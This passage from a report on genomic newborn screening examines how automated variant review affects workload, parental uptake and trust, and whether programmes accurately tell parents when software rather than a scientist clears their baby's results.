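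Provisional results would let a laboratory warn a doctor before the review is complete. Heel-prick laboratories already report presumptive positive results before anyone has confirmed the disease. For sequencing, provisional results would cause many more false alarms, since review can remove most of the flagged cases. Even the existing process worries some families needlessly. One mother in GUARDIAN received a call five weeks after enrolling about a variant linked to a rare genetic disorder. Later tests showed that the variant was unlikely to cause disease, but she told Rentia that the unclear explanations had left her shaken. Provisional results are easiest to defend for time-critical diseases with a quick confirmatory test, where a false alarm lasts days rather than weeks.

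A programme can also classify variants in advance, when no baby is waiting. Kingsmore and colleagues' prototype flags only variants from a prepared list. Six specialists met every week for a year just to choose the diseases. In data from 454,707 UK Biobank participants, the prototype had a specificity of 99.7%. At that rate, a Dutch programme would wrongly flag about 490 babies a year, and reviewing them for two hours each would take less than one full-time post. The real number would probably be higher, because the team had investigated and corrected false positives in the same data before calculating the specificity. The main drawback is that the prototype would miss children whose variants are not on the list. Someone also has to keep the list up to date.

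Finally, a programme can screen fewer genes. Early Check's sequencing covers 169, BabyDetect's 405 and BabyScreen+'s 605, according to Rentia. The time saved depends on which genes the programme drops, because a few produce much of the work. In NewbornsInSA, variants in genes that cause both dominant and recessive conditions often needed a detailed literature review and a team discussion. Removing such a gene could save hours, but children with the disease would not be diagnosed until they had symptoms. Dropping a gene that rarely produces a flagged variant would put children with its disease at risk and save almost no review time. A programme can also reduce the work on a gene without dropping it, as the Generation Study did when it changed its rules for *CFTR*.

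## Parents' acceptance and what they are told about AI

Some professionals in the Groningen study ranked parental acceptance and high uptake above their own control of the software, probably because screening helps only the babies whose parents agree to it. Dutch uptake was 98.8% in 2023, and the professionals Smits and colleagues interviewed did not want sequencing to lower it. Some feared that parents would refuse if the programme stored their child's genomic data and used it for other purposes. They compared this with the distrust of government and vaccines during the COVID-19 pandemic.

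In 2020, the programme detected 1.037 affected babies per 1,000 screened, according to Maheshwari and colleagues. It offered screening for about 166,000 newborns that year. Each percentage point of lost uptake would leave about 1,660 babies unscreened, and at that detection rate, one or two of them would have a disease that the programme would have found.

A broader test can make up for some lost uptake. If uptake falls from $u_0$ to $u_1$, the new programme must detect $u_0/u_1$ times as many affected babies per baby screened to find as many in total as the old one. In a 2016 survey of Australian parents, *Expanding the Australian Newborn Blood Spot Screening Program using genomic sequencing*, 99% would use screening with the current technology and 77% were interested in screening with sequencing. If parents acted on those answers, sequencing would have to find $99/77\approx1.29$ times as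 many affected babies per 1,000 screened to match the current total. Even then, some babies with diseases that the heel prick already detects would lose their early diagnosis. A programme could avoid that loss by letting parents decline sequencing and keep the heel prick.

These figures are about sequencing, and nobody has measured how AI affects uptake. Human oversight can protect uptake only if parents know that the laboratory uses software and care who checks its results.

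### Five conditions for trusting a result

Maheshwari and colleagues are concerned with epistemic trust, which means relying on someone as a source of information. A patient who accepts a doctor's diagnosis trusts the doctor in this sense. They adapt an account by the philosopher Michal Klincewicz and propose that parents can justifiably trust an institution's result when five conditions hold:

| Condition | What it requires |
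|---|---|
| Reliability | The result comes from reliable practice that includes AI, or from an extension of existing practice without AI, or both |
| Professional trust | The professional knows reasonably well how the result came about and has sufficient reason to think it reliable |
| Communication | The professional gives the parents the result with suitable information about how it came about |
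| Recipient trust | The parents understand enough to believe that the professional's account is correct and complete and that the result is reliable |
| Background | Neither side knows of legal, economic or other circumstances that would undermine belief in the result or in the programme's good intentions |

Suppose a future Dutch programme finds two variants in *BTD*, the gene for biotinidase deficiency, in a baby who seems healthy. Databases list one variant as pathogenic. The other is new, and the reviewer classified it as likely pathogenic partly because of a high CAPICE score. The laboratory sends a high-chance result to a medical adviser, who informs the family doctor, who calls the parents.

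Scores that work well in sick patients are not reliable for screening if they are often wrong in healthy babies. As worded, the condition also allows the laboratory to argue that the software merely extends existing practice. That argument would not help these parents, because it does not tell them how often such results are right.

Maheshwari and colleagues consider professional trust satisfied as long as laboratory professionals make the final decision. But the parents hear the result from their family doctor, who probably doesn't know the score or its weaknesses. Doctors routinely rely on laboratories, but this arrangement fails if the parents ask how sure the laboratory is and the doctor has nobody to call.

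Communication fails if a "high chance" of disease reaches parents as "your baby has the disease." Maheshwari and colleagues cite research in which doctors' conversations about newborn screening left out much of what parents needed to understand and were sometimes misleading. They also worry that the opacity of AI could delay communication of a positive result, and therefore treatment. In the call about a positive result, parents mainly need to know that the result may be wrong and how soon the baby needs a test. Clinicians can explain the software later, at the hospital appointment.

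Parents who have hardly slept since the birth may not take in even a good explanation. They may mistake the result for a diagnosis, or dismiss it as a computer error because they have never heard that the programme uses AI. In the Netherlands, parents receive information during pregnancy about newborn screening, which should help if it mentions the AI.

The background condition could fail weeks later if the parents read that the company behind the algorithm stores data outside the EU's data protection rules. The condition depends on what both the parents and the programme know. If the programme concealed this arrangement, the condition would fail from the start, even if the parents never found out and kept trusting the result. If the programme didn't know either, the condition would hold until somebody found out.

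For this baby, an enzyme activity test would soon correct a wrong result, whatever failure caused it. A wrong low-chance result does not lead to such a test, so the same failures could remain hidden.

### What Maheshwari and colleagues would disclose

Maheshwari and colleagues want healthcare institutions to be open about their use of AI. They cite the Dutch algorithm register, which is meant to describe how government bodies use AI. Journalists and patient organisations would probably consult such a register more than new parents would. A register limited to AI might also omit a fixed-rule filter, even if that filter cleared most babies without human review.

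One proposal for the Netherlands is to inform parents through a website in plain language. It is based on the view that the envisaged Dutch use of AI is low-risk, so a website can be enough at first for people who are comfortable online. *Perspectives of parents receiving normal results from genomic newborn screening* (Gwaltney, Halpin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Early Check in North Carolina already provides education, consent and results through an electronic platform.

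Parents with further questions should be able to speak to a person trained to answer them, but this is harder to provide. A midwife told Smits and colleagues that staff shortages leave no time for good counselling about newborn screening. Many of the questions would also concern genetics rather than AI, and interviewees without a genetics background said they would need training in it before they could inform parents.

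Maheshwari and colleagues want organisations that serve public health rather than profit to lead in developing these tools and to make the code open source. Independent experts could then examine the code on behalf of parents, few of whom would read it themselves.

But Maheshwari and colleagues concede that a company's model may be more accurate, and using a less accurate one would mean more missed diagnoses. In a hypothetical example, an open tool detects 80% of the affected babies screened and a commercial one detects 85%. With uptake at 98.8%, the open tool would find 79% of all affected babies. The commercial tool would find as many with uptake at 93%. On this measure alone, public ownership would justify the less accurate tool only if it prevented a fall in uptake of more than about six percentage points. A programme could instead buy the more accurate tool on condition that the company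 permits independent testing and publishes the results.

### What parents say about AI

No published study seems to have asked parents about AI in newborn screening. The closest evidence comes from intensive care and from X-rays.

*Parents' Perspectives on the Use and Development of Predictive AI in Neonatology* (Schuitmaker, Reuvers and colleagues, 2026) reports on three focus groups with 18 Dutch parents whose babies had been in neonatal intensive care. The researchers described one model that detects sepsis early and another that predicts a very premature baby's later development from brain activity. Parents generally welcomed AI as a support for the medical team but insisted on keeping human expertise, oversight and contact. Some worried that doctors would follow the software blindly and ignore what parents had noticed.

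Most parents wanted to know whether the hospital used AI and what it had predicted, although a few thought the AI's recommendations mattered mainly to professionals. Some wanted to be told on admission, and others only once AI had influenced a decision. Many said too much information could cause needless stress.

The parents were more reserved about long-term predictions. One spoke of a "living loss", meaning grief for something that might never happen. Some would rather not know, while others valued a prediction if it led to timely treatment. A high-chance screening result resembles these predictions because the baby often still seems well, but programmes choose conditions for which early treatment helps. All 18 parents had also had a baby in hospital, 16 were women, and the researchers recruited them through a patient organisation.

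Agarwal, Salami and colleagues (2025), in *Parental and carer views on the use of AI in imaging*, surveyed 146 parents and other carers in the UK, mainly about AI that reads children's bone X-rays:

| Statement, shortened | Agreed |
|---|---|
| AI would be more accurate than doctors or nurses | 64% |
| Even if AI is better, I prefer a doctor or nurse to check | 66% |
| AI should only check human judgement, not act alone | 73% |
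| I want to be asked for permission before AI is used | 71% |
| I want to know how accurate the AI is | 72% |
| If AI works alone and makes a mistake, the hospital is responsible | 75% |
| I don't mind who or what reads the scan, if the result is quick | 58% |

At least 44 respondents must have agreed with both of the first two statements, since $93+97-146=44$. These people wanted a human check even though they expected the software to be more accurate. They may have wanted a second safeguard, or someone accountable for the result.

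By the same arithmetic, at least 35 people said both that they preferred a human check and that they didn't mind who or what read the scan. Some respondents may have tended to agree with whatever the survey put to them. More than half had a child who had broken a bone, and most of these said the fracture had at first been missed, which made them more likely to trust AI. The percentages therefore should not be applied to parents of newborns.

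Other surveys that Agarwal and colleagues cite had similar results, though not always as strong. At a children's fracture clinic, 82% of carers were happy for AI to assist staff and 10% were uncomfortable with any use of it. In a US household survey with 1,620 responses, almost 30% said it was "extremely important" to be told when AI is used in their child's care.

### What parents and the public say about sequencing

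Support for sequencing is high in most surveys. In *Parental acceptability of newborn screening expansion in the genomic era*, a survey of 1,640 French parents, 93% supported expanded screening and 89% supported genomic screening. The main change when screening included genetics was a shift from complete to partial acceptance.

*A population-representative survey on attitudes toward genomic newborn screening in Germany* (Doll, Alex and colleagues, 2026) found that 78% of its 2,504 respondents had never heard of this screening, so many people are judging something they know little about. Twenty-seven per cent agreed with a statement expressing discomfort with medical staff examining children's genome data, and another 28% did not know. For people who share that discomfort, a human check has a drawback as well as offering reassurance, because another person sees the baby's data. Automatic clearance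 exposes fewer babies' data to staff.

Discussion can change how people want genomic newborn screening to be run without reducing their support for it. Lynch, Best and colleagues (2024), in *Australian Public Perspectives on Genomic Newborn Screening*, polled 75 members of the public before and after focus groups. Support stayed at 77%, while opposition rose from zero to 7%. In the groups that also discussed how to run such a programme, the share who wanted it run differently from the heel prick test rose from 46% to 74%. Participants generally wanted explicit consent, information during pregnancy, and a clear account of who would have access to the data. They suggested websites, a hotline or a genetic counsellor for questions, much as Maheshwari and colleagues do for AI.

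Asking parents for explicit consent does not necessarily reduce uptake. Australia already requires it for the heel-prick test and screens about 99% of newborns, according to *Optimizing Informed Consent for Australian Newborn Bloodspot Screening and Research*. But parents can consent to screening without understanding it. In German focus groups described in *Tension between the need for certainty and numerous uncertainties* (Doll, Mahal and colleagues, 2025), some parents were unsure whether their baby had ever had the existing screening.

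### Whether "a person checked this" is true

A programme can usually say truthfully that a person checked the variants behind a baby's high-chance result. The same claim is false for a baby who was cleared automatically if parents take it to mean that someone looked at their child's variants.

Even within one study, some low-chance results may have had a manual review and others not. In NewbornsInSA, the first 53 babies whom the script cleared also had a manual review, so it would be true to tell their families that a scientist had reviewed the result. That would no longer be true for babies screened after the laboratory dropped the parallel review, although their families could receive the same letter. Manual review covers only the variants that passed earlier filters, so "a scientist checked your baby's genome" would be too broad for any of these babies.

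Public descriptions of current programmes do not always make clear that software can clear a baby without a person reviewing the results. The notes to BabyScreen+'s gene list state that results "are being analysed and interpreted by experienced laboratory scientists". Yet software cleared 451 of the programme's first 1,000 babies, and the supplement to *Genomic newborn screening* has a table on the rate of "automated low chance results". The Generation Study's entry in ISRCTN, a public registry of studies, says that DNA "will be analysed by scientists", although the study expects manual review for only 3–5% of babies. Both descriptions are defensible because scientists run the whole process, but many parents would probably picture a person looking at their own baby's results.

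Parents in BabyScreen+ who received a low-chance result reported feeling reassured, according to The Medical Republic. But BabyScreen+ warns that these babies still have a small chance of having one of the conditions it screens for.

A more accurate letter could say that software found no variant requiring a scientist's review, that no scientist looked at the baby's variants individually, and how often the software misses an affected baby. The last point is probably the most useful. Suppose one baby in 200 has a condition on the list and the software detects 80% of them. Among babies with a low-chance result, the remaining risk is about

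$$\frac{0.005\times0.2}{1-0.005\times0.8}\approx0.001$$

or one in 1,000. Parents could be reassured by that figure and still know that a sick child needs testing. "A scientist checked this" would give them no such figure, even where it was true.

Parents can be told about automation without being given a choice about it. According to the NHS Genomics Education Programme, parents who join the Generation Study must accept all its elements, including long-term storage and research use of the data. A parent who objected only to automatic clearance would therefore have to decline the whole study, though the baby could still have the heel prick test. Parents could be allowed to opt out of a pathogenicity score, which a reviewer can ignore, but not out of all the software, because nobody can find variants in a genome by hand.

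Programmes could test how parents react to a franker explanation by giving some hospitals a leaflet that describes the software and others the usual one, then comparing uptake and what parents remember.
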